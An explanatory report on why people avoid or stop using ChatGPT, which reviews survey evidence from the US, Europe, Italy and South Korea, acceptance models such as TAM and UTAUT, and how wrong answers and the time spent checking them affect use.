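# Why people hold back from using ChatGPT: accuracy, control, technology anxiety and discomfort with human-like chatbots

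## How do researchers find out what keeps people from using ChatGPT?

ChatGPT is a chatbot made by the American company OpenAI. A user types a question or request in ordinary language, and the program replies with, for example, an explanation, a letter, a summary or computer code. It runs on a large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to produce similar text. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and within two months it had over 100 million monthly users, according to *Why do people use ChatGPT?*, a questionnaire study of early users. Many people have still stayed away from it, or have tried it but used it little.

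Four of the reasons they report concern the tool itself or the feelings it arouses. ChatGPT sometimes gives wrong answers in the same fluent tone as right ones. Some people find it hard to get the content, format or tone they want. Some feel anxious about using the technology or about what fast-moving AI will do to jobs and society. Some find it creepy that a machine writes as if it were a person.

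### Never starting, using little, stopping

People hold back from using ChatGPT in different ways. Some never open it, some use it a few times a year, and others use it daily for a while and then give it up. Researchers often study all of this under the term "adoption", although strictly that means only starting to use it.

The obstacles that keep people from starting to use a technology may not be the ones that keep them from continuing. Venkatesh, Morris and colleagues (2003), in *User Acceptance of Information Technology*, describe a 1999 study by Karahanna and colleagues that compared people with little or no experience of a technology with more experienced users. Among the less experienced, five things predicted adoption: an advantage over the old way of working, ease of use, a chance to try the technology out, results they could point to, and seeing other people use it. Among the experienced,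 only the advantage and the effect on their image mattered.

Small differences in the wording of a survey question can change who counts as a non-user. In 2024 the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, asked people whether they had "ever used" an AI chatbot. In 2026 it asked whether they "ever use" one (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026, *Americans and AI 2026*). Someone who tried ChatGPT twice in 2023 and then lost interest would have said yes to the old question and would probably say no to the new one. The non-users of 2026 therefore include people who never began and people who quit, in unknown proportions. They do not include light users. In the 2026 survey, 31 percent of chatbot users said they used one less often than several times a week, but Pew asked only non-users about their reasons for not using chatbots.

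Stopping is the hardest of these to study because researchers have to find people after they have left. More often, they ask current users whether they intend to continue. *Motivational determinants of continuance usage intention for generative AI* (Kim and Baek, 2025) did this with ChatGPT users in the United States and identified user-friendliness and playfulness as the key factors. These findings help explain why people keep using ChatGPT, but they are only indirect evidence of why others stop.

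### The kinds of evidence

The most direct way to find out why people don't use chatbots is to show them a list of possible reasons. In *Why don't people use chatbots?*, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) asked 2,502 American adults who never use chatbots whether each of five statements was a major reason, a minor reason or not a reason. The statements, shown in random order, covered not knowing how to use chatbots, not being interested, not trusting chatbots to give accurate information, expecting other people's judgment, and concern about personal information.

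The main strength of such a survey is its sample. Pew weights its panel to match the adult population, so the shares describe American non-users in general, with a margin of error of about two percentage points. But respondents can choose only from the listed reasons, so the survey can't show how common an unlisted reason is. Of the four barriers above, Pew listed only inaccuracy. It left out creepiness and anxiety, and the closest option to trouble with the output was not knowing how to use a chatbot, which is a lack of skill.

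It is also hard to tell from the answers what keeps people from using chatbots. The five "major reason" shares add up to 191 percent, so the average non-user gave nearly two major reasons, and nobody knows which would have been enough alone. Someone with no use for a chatbot may well agree, when asked, that chatbots are also inaccurate, even if that isn't why they don't use one.

Open questions let people answer in their own words instead of choosing from a list. For *Why do people use ChatGPT?*, researchers recruited people online in January 2023, asked them to explain in a few sentences why they used ChatGPT, and sorted the answers into themes. Two researchers agreed on 85 percent of the coding, and a third coded 50 answers as a check. Productivity came up in 55 percent of the answers and curiosity about a new technology in 51 percent. The same method works for studying why people hold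 back from using ChatGPT, and it can bring up reasons that no researcher had thought of. The percentages only count people who thought of a reason unprompted and typed it, so they tend to be lower than percentages from a list. Interviewers can also ask what happened next and whether annoyance or unease really changed what the person did, but interviews usually involve too few people to show how common anything is.

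Experiments are the best way to test cause and effect. A researcher could randomly assign people to talk to either a chatbot with a human name and a chatty manner or one that gives the same answers in a flat, impersonal style. If the people in the chatty group report more unease and less wish to continue, the style is the likely cause, because random assignment makes the groups alike on average in everything else. But a ten-minute session with an unfamiliar chatbot is very different from deciding over months whether ChatGPT is worth using.

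Much of the academic work on ChatGPT consists of questionnaire surveys based on an acceptance model, a statistical model that predicts the intention to use a technology from people's beliefs about it. *Determinants of ChatGPT Adoption in Academe & Other Fields* (Elinzano and Ching, 2024) reviewed 53 empirical studies, of which 17 used the Technology Acceptance Model (TAM), 15 the Unified Theory of Acceptance and Use of Technology (UTAUT), and 8 UTAUT2, an extension of UTAUT. Thirty-eight of the 53 were about education, so this literature largely describes students and their teachers.

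### From beliefs to intention to use

TAM goes back to Davis (1989), in *Perceived Usefulness, Perceived Ease of Use, and User Acceptance of Information Technology*. It starts from two beliefs. Perceived usefulness is the belief that a system would improve one's performance at work, and perceived ease of use is the belief that using it would take no effort. Respondents rate several statements for each belief, typically from 1 to 7, and the researcher combines the ratings into a score. The model then runs in steps:

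1. Ease of use raises usefulness, since a tool that takes less effort gives more back.
2. Both beliefs raise the intention to use the system.
3. Intention leads to use.

Davis found that usefulness correlated more strongly with actual use than ease of use did. Davis, Bagozzi and Warshaw (1989), in *User Acceptance of Computer Technology*, then followed 107 students who were new to a word processor. After 14 weeks, usefulness explained more than half of the variation in students' intentions to use it, while the small effect of ease of use had faded.

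One of the six standard statements about ease of use in the TAM questionnaire is about whether it would be "easy to get the system to do what I want it to do". That is close to output control, a user's ability to get the content, format, tone and consistency they want. But TAM combines it into one score with statements about how easy the system is to learn, so the score may not show whether people struggle with ChatGPT's output.

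By 2003 there were eight competing models with 32 predictors between them. Venkatesh and colleagues tested all eight on 215 employees in four organisations that were introducing new software. They questioned the employees just after training, one month later and three months later, and took actual use from the system logs over six months. UTAUT is their merger of the eight, and it has four main predictors. Performance expectancy is roughly TAM's usefulness and effort expectancy its ease of use. Social influence is the belief that people who matter think one should use the system. These three feed intention. The fourth, facilitating conditions, is the belief that one has the resources, knowledge and support to use the system, and it acts on use directly, alongside intention. It overlaps heavily with perceived behavioural control, a person's belief that they have the skill, resources and freedom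 to use a tool. (Despite the name, this is not output control. A student may have every permission and skill needed and still get essays in the wrong tone.)

UTAUT accounted for about 70 percent of the differences in intention, compared with 17 to 53 percent for the older models. The 70 percent figure depends on letting the strength of each link vary with age, gender, experience and whether use was voluntary. Without those adjustments, UTAUT accounted for 31 to 42 percent.

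Venkatesh and colleagues also tested anxiety, with statements such as "The system is somewhat intimidating to me", and dropped it. In one of the older models, anxious employees had weaker intentions to use the system just after training, but anxiety added no predictive power once the model included effort expectancy. They favour the explanation that anxiety makes a system seem harder to use, which in turn weakens the intention to use it. If so, anxiety can hold people back even when its coefficient is near zero, because another predictor accounts for its effect. The same can happen with any of the feelings that researchers study in ChatGPT users.

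TAM and UTAUT were not designed for chatbots, so researchers have been adding predictors, or "constructs", to make them fit. Elinzano and Ching list trust, self-efficacy (confidence in one's own ability to use the tool), openness to new technology, perceived risk, and anthropomorphism (seeing human qualities in something that is not human). *Understanding students' adoption of the ChatGPT chatbot in higher education*, by Polyportis and Pachos-Fokialis, surveyed 355 students in the Netherlands using a revised UTAUT that added anthropomorphism, trust, design novelty and institutional policy. Other researchers put anxiety back in, or add creepiness, the uneasy feeling about something whose nature or intentions are unclear. Researchers choose which constructs to include, and that choice affects every other number in the model.

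### Reading a standardised coefficient

Acceptance-model studies report their results as standardised coefficients, written β. A β measures how many standard deviations higher or lower the outcome is when one predictor is one standard deviation higher and the others stay the same. A standard deviation is, very roughly, the typical distance of a person's score from the average.

In an invented study, people rate their use of ChatGPT on a scale from 1 to 7, with a standard deviation of 1.8 points, and creepiness has a β of −0.13. The minus sign means that people who find ChatGPT creepier use it less. If two people differ by one standard deviation in creepiness but are alike on every other predictor, the one who finds ChatGPT creepier would on average score about 0.23 points lower on use (0.13 × 1.8 ≈ 0.23), say 3.77 instead of 4. Even if they were two standard deviations apart, one well below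 average on creepiness and the other well above it, the gap would be less than half a point.

In a large enough sample, a β of −0.13 will be "statistically significant", which means only that chance alone would rarely produce a link this strong. Significance doesn't measure how large the link is. For comparison, the β of intention on logged use in the UTAUT study was about 0.59.

The negative relationship between creepiness and use also doesn't show which one affects the other. Creepiness may keep people from using ChatGPT, or people who seldom use it may keep finding it creepy because they never get used to it. Researchers can't distinguish between these explanations with a survey that measures creepiness and use at the same time.

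### What the numbers leave out

Many acceptance-model studies measure intention but not use, and people do not always do what they intend. The correlation between intention and use was 0.63 in the word-processor study. In the UTAUT study, intention and facilitating conditions together accounted for 38 percent of the differences in logged use, and for 53 percent once age and experience were included. Those are good results for this kind of research, but the conditions were favourable, because participants were newly trained and had a particular program in front of them. Asking people how much they use a tool is better than asking what they intend, but it relies on memory and honesty, so *Empirical Evaluation of the Revised Technology Acceptance Model*, an early follow-up to TAM, measured actual use of an e-mail system instead. Researchers who survey ChatGPT users seldom have logs to check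 the answers against.

Surveying only users leaves out the people whom the barriers stopped. *Why do people use ChatGPT?* deliberately excluded 59 respondents with too little experience of the chatbot, which was sensible for studying why people use it but would be a problem in a study of barriers. If everyone who finds ChatGPT very creepy avoids it, for example, a survey of users would include only people who find it mildly creepy or not creepy at all. Creepiness would then vary little among respondents, and its coefficient could be near zero even though the feeling had kept many others away. Users' complaints also differ in kind from those of non-users, because users have seen ChatGPT get things wrong, whereas non-users may only have heard that it does.

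Finally, many surveys are not about ChatGPT alone. Pew's 2026 question was about "an artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot like ChatGPT, Gemini or Copilot". Forty-nine percent of American adults said they use such a chatbot and 44 percent said they use ChatGPT, so roughly one adult in twenty uses some chatbot but not ChatGPT. Pew counted these people as users and didn't ask whether they have anything against ChatGPT. Questions about "generative AI tools" are even broader because the phrase includes image and video generators, and a respondent who dislikes AI pictures may answer with those in mind.

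## What reasons do non-users give?

Non-users most often say that they aren't interested in chatbots or don't need them. That answer ranked first in the Pew Research Center's American survey, the European Union's official statistics and the South Korean government's largest internet survey. Other reasons vary more by country and by the question asked. Many Americans mention privacy and wrong answers, while older Koreans are more likely than younger ones to say that they don't know how to use the tools.

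### How many Americans never use a chatbot

Gottfried and colleagues surveyed 5,119 American adults for Pew between 17 and 23 February 2026. Forty-nine percent said they use a chatbot and 51 percent said they never do. In August 2024, 33 percent had used one. The share of adults using ChatGPT rose from 18 percent in July 2023 to 23 percent in early 2024, 34 percent in early 2025 and 44 percent in February 2026. Growth was probably a little faster than this, because the older questions also counted people who had tried a chatbot and stopped.

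The share of adults who had heard nothing at all about chatbots fell from 28 percent in August 2024 to 13 percent in February 2026. The share who had heard of chatbots but didn't use them stayed at about 38 percent, assuming that the 13 percent who had heard nothing in 2026 were all among the 51 percent who didn't use chatbots. The 38 percent weren't all the same people in both years, but hearing about chatbots doesn't turn everyone into a user.

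Non-use rises with age. Gottfried and colleagues found that 34 percent of adults under 30 never use a chatbot, compared with 39 percent of those aged 30 to 49, 58 percent of those aged 50 to 64, and 77 percent of those 65 and older. Use rises with income, from 41 percent of lower-income adults to 66 percent of upper-income adults. Rates hardly differ between men and women or between Republicans and Democrats.

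These numbers have two limitations. First, Pew's panel answers mostly online, and only about 3 percent of the people Pew set out to reach took part, counting refusals at every stage of recruitment. Pew's weighting corrects for age, education, frequency of internet use and other traits, but people who dislike technology may be less willing to join such a panel. Second, the numbers are getting old. In October 2026, *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026) still relied on the February survey for the statement that about half of adults use chatbots.

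### Pew's five reasons

The table shows how Pew's 2,502 non-users rated the five listed reasons. The last column converts the "major reason" shares into shares of all American adults.

| Reason | Major reason | Minor reason | Major or minor | Not a reason | Major reason, % of all adults |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Not interested in using them | 60% | 23% | 83% | 16% | 31% |
| Concerned about use of personal information | 54% | 24% | 79% | 20% | 28% |
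| Don't trust them to give accurate information | 45% | 30% | 76% | 23% | 23% |
| Don't know how to use them | 29% | 26% | 55% | 44% | 15% |
| Think others will judge them | 3% | 11% | 14% | 85% | 2% |

(Some rows are a point off because of rounding.)

Forty-five percent of non-users call distrust of the information a major reason for not using chatbots. Non-users are 51 percent of adults, so this group makes up about 23 percent of all American adults (0.45 × 0.51 ≈ 0.23). Some of them might still not use chatbots if the answers became reliable, because most gave other reasons as well. The share of Americans who distrust chatbots may be higher than 23 percent, since many users may distrust them too.

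Pew did not publish how often non-users gave particular reasons together, but the totals set a lower limit. Eighty-three percent of non-users gave lack of interest as a major or minor reason, and 76 percent gave distrust of the information. These add up to 159 percent, so at least 59 percent of non-users gave both reasons. That means at least three-quarters of the people who cited distrust also said they weren't interested.

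Only 16 percent of non-users, or about 8 percent of all adults, said that lack of interest played no part. These people might otherwise want to use a chatbot, and they are the non-users most clearly held back by concerns about privacy or accuracy, or by lack of skill. It is hard to say what would change the minds of the other non-users.

Lack of interest can mean different things, though. One person may have tried ChatGPT, found no use for it and stopped. Another may have lost interest after reading about a lawyer who relied on court cases that a chatbot had made up, in which case inaccuracy led to the lack of interest. A third may never have thought about chatbots. Pew's question doesn't distinguish between them. In the terms of the Technology Acceptance Model, the first person found the tool's usefulness low, but the third has hardly formed a belief about it.

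Some respondents may have known almost nothing about chatbots. Pew gave the list of reasons to every non-user, including those who had just said they had heard nothing at all about chatbots. That group was 13 percent of adults, and if all of them were non-users, they made up about a quarter of the people answering (13 out of 51). The list didn't include not having heard of chatbots, so they had to give other reasons, and "not interested" or "don't know how to use them" would have been natural choices.

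Sixty-seven percent of non-users thought they were unlikely to use a chatbot in the next 12 months, with 40 percent saying not at all likely and 27 percent not too likely. Another 16 percent said somewhat likely, 5 percent said extremely or very likely, and 12 percent weren't sure. If everyone who said at least somewhat likely did start, and nobody quit, the share of adults using chatbots would rise by about 11 points to 60 percent. That would be roughly the pace of growth between 2024 and 2026, so chatbot use could keep growing even though most non-users don't expect to start.

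### Privacy worries among users and non-users

Privacy is a close second in Pew's table. But Pew asked only non-users about the five reasons, so the table doesn't show whether a given worry is more common among them than among users.

In the same survey, Gottfried and colleagues also asked all adults whether the growing use of AI would make their personal information more secure or less secure. Seventy-one percent said less secure and 3 percent said more. Non-users are 51 percent of adults, so even if all of them said less secure, the other 20 points must come from users, who are 49 percent of adults. This means at least four in ten people who use chatbots do so despite expecting AI to make their information less secure.

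Non-users may still worry more, or have more to lose. The question was also about AI in general, not about what happens to the text people type into ChatGPT. But a concern that so many users share probably isn't enough by itself to keep most people away. It may matter more to someone who sees little use for a chatbot, because they would get little benefit in return for the risk.

### Europe: one main reason

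Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, first asked about AI in its 2025 survey of how households and individuals use digital technology. National statistical offices surveyed people aged 16 to 74, mostly in the second quarter of the year. The questions covered generative AI tools in general, not only chatbots. Non-users were people who had not used such a tool in the previous three months, even if they had tried one earlier.

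According to Eurostat's *Use of artificial intelligence by individuals* (2026), 33 percent of people in the EU had used generative AI in those three months, from 18 percent in Romania and 20 percent in Italy to 48 percent in Denmark. Use differed by age even more than in the United States, from 64 percent of people aged 16 to 24 to 7 percent of those aged 65 to 74.

Eurostat reports the main reason that non-users gave:

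- no need: 64 percent
- not knowing how to use the tools: 14 percent
- not knowing that the tools existed: 9 percent
- concerns about privacy or security: 7 percent

Multiplying by the 67 percent who were non-users, as with Pew's figures, shows that about 43 percent of all Europeans in this age range were non-users mainly because they saw no need for generative AI, and only about 5 percent mainly because of privacy or security.

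Privacy is cited by 7 percent in Eurostat's figures and 54 percent in Pew's, but Eurostat's figures cover only the main reason, while Pew's respondents could call several reasons major. Together, the results suggest that many non-users worry about privacy but few consider it their main reason. Both ways of asking lead to the same conclusion about lack of need or interest.

However, not needing ChatGPT isn't quite the same as not being interested in it. A retired person may be curious about it but have no letters or reports to write, which fits Eurostat's answer about need. An office worker may have plenty of suitable tasks but not want to hand them over, which fits Pew's answer about interest.

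### People who can't and people who don't want to

Lessons might help non-users who say they don't know how to use a chatbot, but they will do little for those who have looked at one and decided they don't need it.

Savoldi, Attanasio and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI Practices, Literacy, and Divides*, surveyed 1,906 Italian-speaking adults between May and August 2025. The survey found 373 non-users, defined as people who had used none of the listed chatbots in the past 12 months. Of these, 151 (40.5 percent) either didn't know that chatbots existed or didn't know how to use them. The other 222 (59.5 percent) were deliberate non-users, who preferred not to use chatbots or saw no use for them.

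Non-users also reported what might lead them to start. Among those who lacked knowledge or skills, 70.2 percent wanted help in understanding and using chatbots, and only 12.6 percent had no interest at all in future use. Among deliberate non-users, 31.9 percent had no interest at all, so about two-thirds didn't rule it out completely. Both groups wanted guarantees about privacy and reliability, which suggests that people who give another reason for staying away can still care about wrong answers.

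People who had used similar technology were more likely to use chatbots. Savoldi and colleagues counted how many of five older language tools, such as machine translation and voice assistants, each person had used. With each additional tool, people had about 1.86 times the odds of using a chatbot, after adjusting for age, gender, education, income and region. For example, if half of one group used chatbots, about 65 percent of an otherwise similar group that had used one more tool would. This fits the idea that lack of skill holds some people back, but it could also be that people who enjoy new technology try more tools of every kind, including chatbots.

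The sample is the study's main weakness. People chose to take part after seeing the survey on social media, in messaging apps or in the news, and 80 percent of them were chatbot users. Eurostat found that only 20 percent of people in Italy used generative AI that year, although over a shorter period. Sixty-nine percent of the sample were graduates, compared with about 15 percent of the Italian population. Savoldi and colleagues argue that such an educated sample understates the divide. If so, the share of Italian non-users who lack knowledge or skills is probably higher than 40.5 percent. Because the sample included just 373 self-selected non-users, it's safer to rely on the contrast between the two groups than on their exact sizes.

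South Korea's Ministry of Science and ICT ran a much larger survey, covering 50,750 people in 22,671 households, for its 2025 report on internet use, released in March 2026. According to the Korean technology news site DigitalToday, 44.5 percent had used generative AI, up from 33.3 percent a year earlier. Of the 55.5 percent who had not, 49.5 percent gave lack of interest or need as the reason. The survey covered everyone aged three or older, so the non-users include small children, and the overall figures are not directly comparable with those for adults elsewhere.

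Non-users' reasons differ by age. About a quarter of those in their sixties (25.3 percent) and of those aged 70 or older (26.1 percent) said they didn't know how to use the tools, more than in other age groups. Lee (2026), in *AI 챗봇 안 쓰는 미국 성인 51%, 거절인가 밀려남인가*, a blog article based partly on Korean press reports, writes that 68.2 percent of non-users aged 12 to 19 and 56.0 percent of those in their twenties had no interest or need. Lee concludes that young non-users have mostly made a choice and older ones have been shut out. The claim about young non-users is plausible, but the claim about older ones goes too far, since roughly three-quarters of them gave some answer other than not knowing how.

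Lack of skill was a more common reason in a second Korean government survey. Son, a DigitalToday reporter, wrote that 38.9 percent of its respondents had used generative AI, up from 24.0 percent in 2024 and 12.3 percent in 2023. Lee adds that the survey covered 4,324 people aged 18 to 72 who go online every day by smartphone, and that 63.5 percent of the non-users said they didn't know how to use the tools or found them hard to learn. Cost was mentioned by 59.2 percent, and since the two shares add up to more than 100 percent, many people must have given both reasons. Neither Pew's list nor Eurostat's included cost. ChatGPT has a free version, so some of these non-users may not have known that they could try it without paying.

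### Which of the four barriers the surveys offered

Pew's published questionnaire lists the answers people could choose from. Eurostat's *Individuals*, the data table on reasons for not using generative AI, lists those for the European survey, and Statistics Norway's *ICT usage in households* (2025) lists the same five for Norway.

| Possible reason | Pew | Eurostat |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong answers | Yes | No |
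| Difficulty controlling the output | No | No |
| Technology anxiety or AI anxiety | No | No |
| Creepiness | No | No |
| Lack of interest or need | Yes ("not interested") | Yes ("no need") |
| Privacy | Yes | Yes, together with security and safety |
| Not knowing how to use the tools | Yes | Yes |
| Not knowing that the tools exist | No | Yes |
| Other people's judgment | Yes | No |
| Any other reason | No | Yes |

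Pew offered one of the four barriers as an answer, and Eurostat offered none. A European who avoided ChatGPT because it gets things wrong had to choose "other", or perhaps "no need" if they felt an unreliable tool was no use to them. Someone afraid of AI might have chosen "concerns about privacy, security, or safety", since safety can mean many things.

The four main reasons that Eurostat reports add up to 94 percent, which leaves about 6 percent for "other". That 6 percent includes every European non-user who chose "other" because of wrong answers, anxiety, creepiness, cost, moral objections or anything else. These barriers could affect more people than that. For example, someone who found ChatGPT's friendly manner unsettling and stopped using it after five minutes could truthfully tell Eurostat that they had no need for it, and tell Pew that they weren't interested.

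## How much do wrong answers deter people?

Forty-five percent of the American non-users in Pew's survey said distrust of chatbots' information was a major reason for not using them. But many people who use ChatGPT also distrust it. Studies of users suggest that wrong answers change what people use ChatGPT for and how much they check its answers. There is much less evidence that wrong answers make people stop using it.

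### Why false answers are hard to spot

Researchers call a fluent statement by a language model a "hallucination" if it is false or unsupported. For example, if a user asks for court rulings on a point of law, ChatGPT might invent one with a believable name, date and judge.

A language model writes an answer piece by piece, each time picking a likely continuation of the text so far. When a fact appears often in the training text, the likely continuation is usually true. But an obscure chemist's birthday may appear once or not at all, so many dates are about equally likely, and the model can state any of them in a normal-sounding sentence.

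*Why language models hallucinate* (BrainAI Pro, 2025), a summary of OpenAI's own explanation, attributes part of the problem to how developers test models. Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 20 percent chance of being right gains 0.2 points on average by guessing and none by answering "I don't know", so developers who aim for high scores end up with models that guess. If a wrong answer lost a point, guessing would lose 0.6 points on average (0.2 − 0.8). OpenAI proposes this kind of scoring, which penalises confident errors.

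The wording of a wrong answer gives users little warning. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, had an AI judge examine the wrong answers that 18 models gave to simple questions. OpenAI's models expressed doubt or offered an alternative in only 7 percent of their wrong answers, compared with 14 percent for Google's models and 39 percent for Anthropic's. The researchers didn't examine the correct answers, so a hedge may not be a reliable sign of an error. Someone who knows the subject may notice a mistake anyway, but people often ask ChatGPT about things they don't know.

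### How often ChatGPT is wrong now

*Humanity's First Exam* is also the best independent test of current models' reliability. It has 544 questions that most people can answer, such as how many mugs in a photograph have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 groups of four close variants. Kelly and colleagues, who work at Google, put each question to each model six times, without web search or other tools.

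They report the chance that a single answer is right and the chance that a model gets a whole group right every time. The second requires all 16 answers to be correct, from four tries at each of the four variants.

| OpenAI model | Right on one try | Right every time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 86.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 96.1% | 79.1% |
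| GPT-6.1 Terra | 94.7% | 76.4% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 25.6% |

GPT-6.2 Astra was right 97.8 percent of the time on one try, and it got all 16 answers to a question right 92.4 percent of the time. If its mistakes fell at random, it would do so only about 70 percent of the time, but they cluster on particular questions. Allowing four tries raised the chance of at least one right answer only to 97.9 percent. So when this model gets a question wrong, asking again rarely helps, and a user who gets the same answer twice has learned little about whether it is true.

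Volunteers without tools also made mistakes, answering 90.8 percent of the original questions correctly even though the researchers had removed those that fewer than three in four people solved. On a single try, GPT-6.2 Astra probably does better than the average person. But the models make mistakes where people don't expect them. About three-quarters of wrong answers came from misreading images, for instance by miscounting objects. GPT-6.2 Astra was right every time for about 97 percent of the groups of text-only questions, compared with 89 percent of those with images.

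These figures may understate ChatGPT's everyday accuracy because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong, which makes the test harder than normal use. They may also overstate it because the table shows the models at their highest reasoning setting, which gives them the most time to work on a problem. OpenAI runs its safety tests at the lowest settings because these cover "the vast majority of usage". At low effort, GPT-6.2 Astra's rate of being right every time falls by 18 to 20 points, to about 73 percent.

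The exam also has little to do with obscure facts, where hallucination is most likely. For those, the public depends largely on OpenAI's own tests, which are hard to interpret. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for a model released in September, opens with seven points that users should know, on matters such as hacking, attempts to get round the safeguards, and monitoring. None is about factual errors in ordinary answers. OpenAI did run an internal hallucination test, but two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, told Fortune (2026) that the card does not always explain properly how the company carried out its evaluations. Less than three weeks after publishing the card, OpenAI corrected the model's scores on HealthBench, a test of answers about health, because it had set the test up wrongly.

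OpenAI has published a comparison of GPT-5.5 Instant, which became ChatGPT's default model in May 2026, with its predecessor. According to Claimer's *Public evidence library*, a website that tracks companies' claims, the new model made 52.5 percent fewer hallucinated claims on high-stakes questions in medicine, law and finance, and 37.3 percent fewer inaccurate claims in conversations users had flagged for factual errors. These percentages don't show how often the model is wrong, because a fall from 20 to 9.5 percent and one from 2 to 0.95 percent are both 52.5 percent reductions.

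Measured error rates depend heavily on the test. Creative Collaboration's *OpenAI says GPT-5 hallucinates less* (2025) reports that GPT-5 made incorrect claims 9.6 percent of the time, down from 12.9 percent for GPT-4o. The news site Aigazine describes a later OpenAI test in which 1.1 percent of the claims by GPT-5 Thinking, a version that reasons for longer, were incorrect. The rate for GPT-5.2 Thinking was 0.8 percent, but 5.8 percent of its responses contained at least one major error, since a response usually makes several claims. OpenAI has since replaced all of these models.

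Most of the research on users dates from 2023 to 2025, so it describes how people reacted to models that were wrong more often than today's.

### What users say about accuracy

In *ChatGPT-5 in Secondary Education*, Sivenas (2025) gave 109 sixteen-year-olds in three Greek schools about eight hours of lessons with ChatGPT. Only 34 had used generative AI before. The students wrote CVs, summarised documents and made quizzes. They also asked ChatGPT factual questions that Sivenas knew it would get wrong, and then looked up the correct answers.

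Sivenas interviewed 36 of the students afterwards. Twenty-one were unsure whether what ChatGPT told them was accurate, and nine said its answers needed checking, which could take time. All 21 had read the notice under the text box about wrong replies, but 20 of them thought it referred only to calculations and had not understood that ChatGPT could also get facts wrong.

Twenty-nine students still saw ChatGPT as a way to gain knowledge, and many said they would mainly ask about topics they already knew something about, so they could spot mistakes. Sivenas calls this "epistemic safeguarding". Seven students expected to learn new things from ChatGPT without questioning its answers.

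An earlier study with GPT-4o found much the same. In *Artificial Intelligence in Secondary Education*, Sivenas and Maragkaki (2026) report on 45 Greek students who tried the chatbot in May 2024 and then answered open questions in writing. Before the lessons, 42 of them believed it never made errors. Afterwards, 16 named doubts about its truthfulness as a constraint, and some of those 16 said the extra time needed to check its answers would discourage them from using it.

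The share of students with doubts was 36 percent in the earlier study and 58 percent in the later one. This doesn't show that students have grown more sceptical, because the later students volunteered for interviews and their lessons covered hallucination at much greater length. In both studies, students had just seen ChatGPT fail in class, so it is not surprising that they mentioned it. Neither study later checked whether they kept to familiar topics.

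In *eHealth literacy and attitudes towards use of artificial intelligence among university students*, Alam, Abdullahi and colleagues (2025) surveyed 237 university students in the United Arab Emirates between April and July 2024. About 63 percent said they were concerned about the reliability of ChatGPT's information, and only 37 percent considered it a reliable source. Yet 77 percent said it saved them time, and 54 percent said they used it for university assignments. At least 40 of the students must therefore have used it for assignments despite worrying about its reliability. The true number is probably higher, since 40 is the smallest overlap these percentages allow.

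Reliability wasn't the students' most common worry. About 72 percent feared being accused of plagiarism, and 71 percent feared becoming too dependent on technology like ChatGPT. The sample was self-selected and smaller than the 380 students the researchers had calculated they needed.

Students were more cautious about health. Seventy percent said ChatGPT helped them understand difficult topics, but 31 percent thought it would help them diagnose their own symptoms, and 45 percent disagreed.

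In *Attitudes toward the use of ChatGPT to seek oncological information*, Durosini, Masiero and colleagues (2025) asked 74 healthy Italian adults to read a conversation in which an imaginary patient asks ChatGPT to explain a cancer report. The participants described their thoughts, concerns and emotions in their own words. Nine feared incorrect information and three more expressed distrust, mainly over reliability, while 21 expressed trust. Another 13 were uneasy because they couldn't tell how ChatGPT arrives at its answers. Forty of the 74 had used ChatGPT before, but only six had used it for health. That gap may partly reflect caution, though healthy people also have fewer medical reports to ask about.

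### When checking costs more than it saves

Students in both Greek studies mentioned the time that checking takes. Suppose a task takes 30 minutes by hand, while writing a request to ChatGPT and getting a draft takes 5 minutes. The user then checks the draft. If the check turns up a serious error, the user discards the draft and does the task by hand after all, which takes another 30 minutes. On average the total is

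5 + checking time + (share of faulty drafts × 30)

and ChatGPT saves time only if this comes to less than 30 minutes.

| Checking time | Total if 2% of drafts are faulty | Total if 10% are faulty | Total if 30% are faulty | ChatGPT stops saving time when |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 min | 10.6 min | 13 min | 19 min | 67% are faulty |
| 10 min | 15.6 min | 18 min | 24 min | 50% are faulty |
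| 15 min | 20.6 min | 23 min | 29 min | 33% are faulty |
| 20 min | 25.6 min | 28 min | 34 min | 17% are faulty |
| 25 min | 30.6 min | 33 min | 39 min | any are faulty |

In this example, checking time matters more than the error rate. Cutting the share of faulty drafts from 10 to 2 percent saves 2.4 minutes per task, while cutting checking time from 20 minutes to 10 saves 10 minutes. A more accurate model therefore saves little time unless people also check less, and it is hard to know when that is safe.

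Checking time depends on the user as well as the task. A history teacher may need 5 minutes to check a summary of the French Revolution. A student who has to look everything up may need 25, in which case ChatGPT would save no time even if it were never wrong. Students therefore have a good reason to use ChatGPT only on topics they know, but this also means that it saves the least time for those with the most to learn.

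Users can also skip the check and accept the risk. With 2 percent of drafts faulty and a 10-minute check, checking and redoing faulty drafts take 10.6 minutes per task on average. Skipping the check is therefore worthwhile if an unnoticed error would do less harm than losing 530 minutes (10.6 ÷ 0.02), or nearly nine hours. A poor suggestion for a birthday present does far less harm than that, but a wrong dose of medicine may do far more, so someone who knows that ChatGPT makes mistakes can use it every day without checking and still refuse to ask it about medicines.

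(The calculation assumes that a check catches every error. If it misses some, checking is worth less than the table suggests, and risky tasks become even less attractive.)

### Does trust predict use?

Acceptance models measure the link between trust and use, but only among people who already use ChatGPT. In *Investigating the Impact of User Trust on the Adoption and Use*, Choudhury and Shamszare surveyed 607 American adults who used ChatGPT at least once a month. In February and March 2023, respondents rated seven statements about trust and three about their intention to use ChatGPT, and reported how often they used it on a four-step scale from once a month to almost every day.

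The standardised coefficient (β) from trust to intention was 0.711, which is very strong. The direct link from trust to use was much weaker, at 0.221, and the link from intention to use was 0.114. Trust can also affect use through intention, which adds about 0.081 (0.711 × 0.114), for a total of 0.302. The paper mislabels this total as a direct effect.

The standard deviation of use was 1.10 steps, so a person whose trust was one standard deviation higher than another's used ChatGPT about a third of a step more (0.302 × 1.10 ≈ 0.33). One step is, for example, the difference between using it once a week and using it more than once a week. Trust and intention together accounted for 9.8 percent of the variation in use, and the rest came from other things, such as how often people had a task for it.

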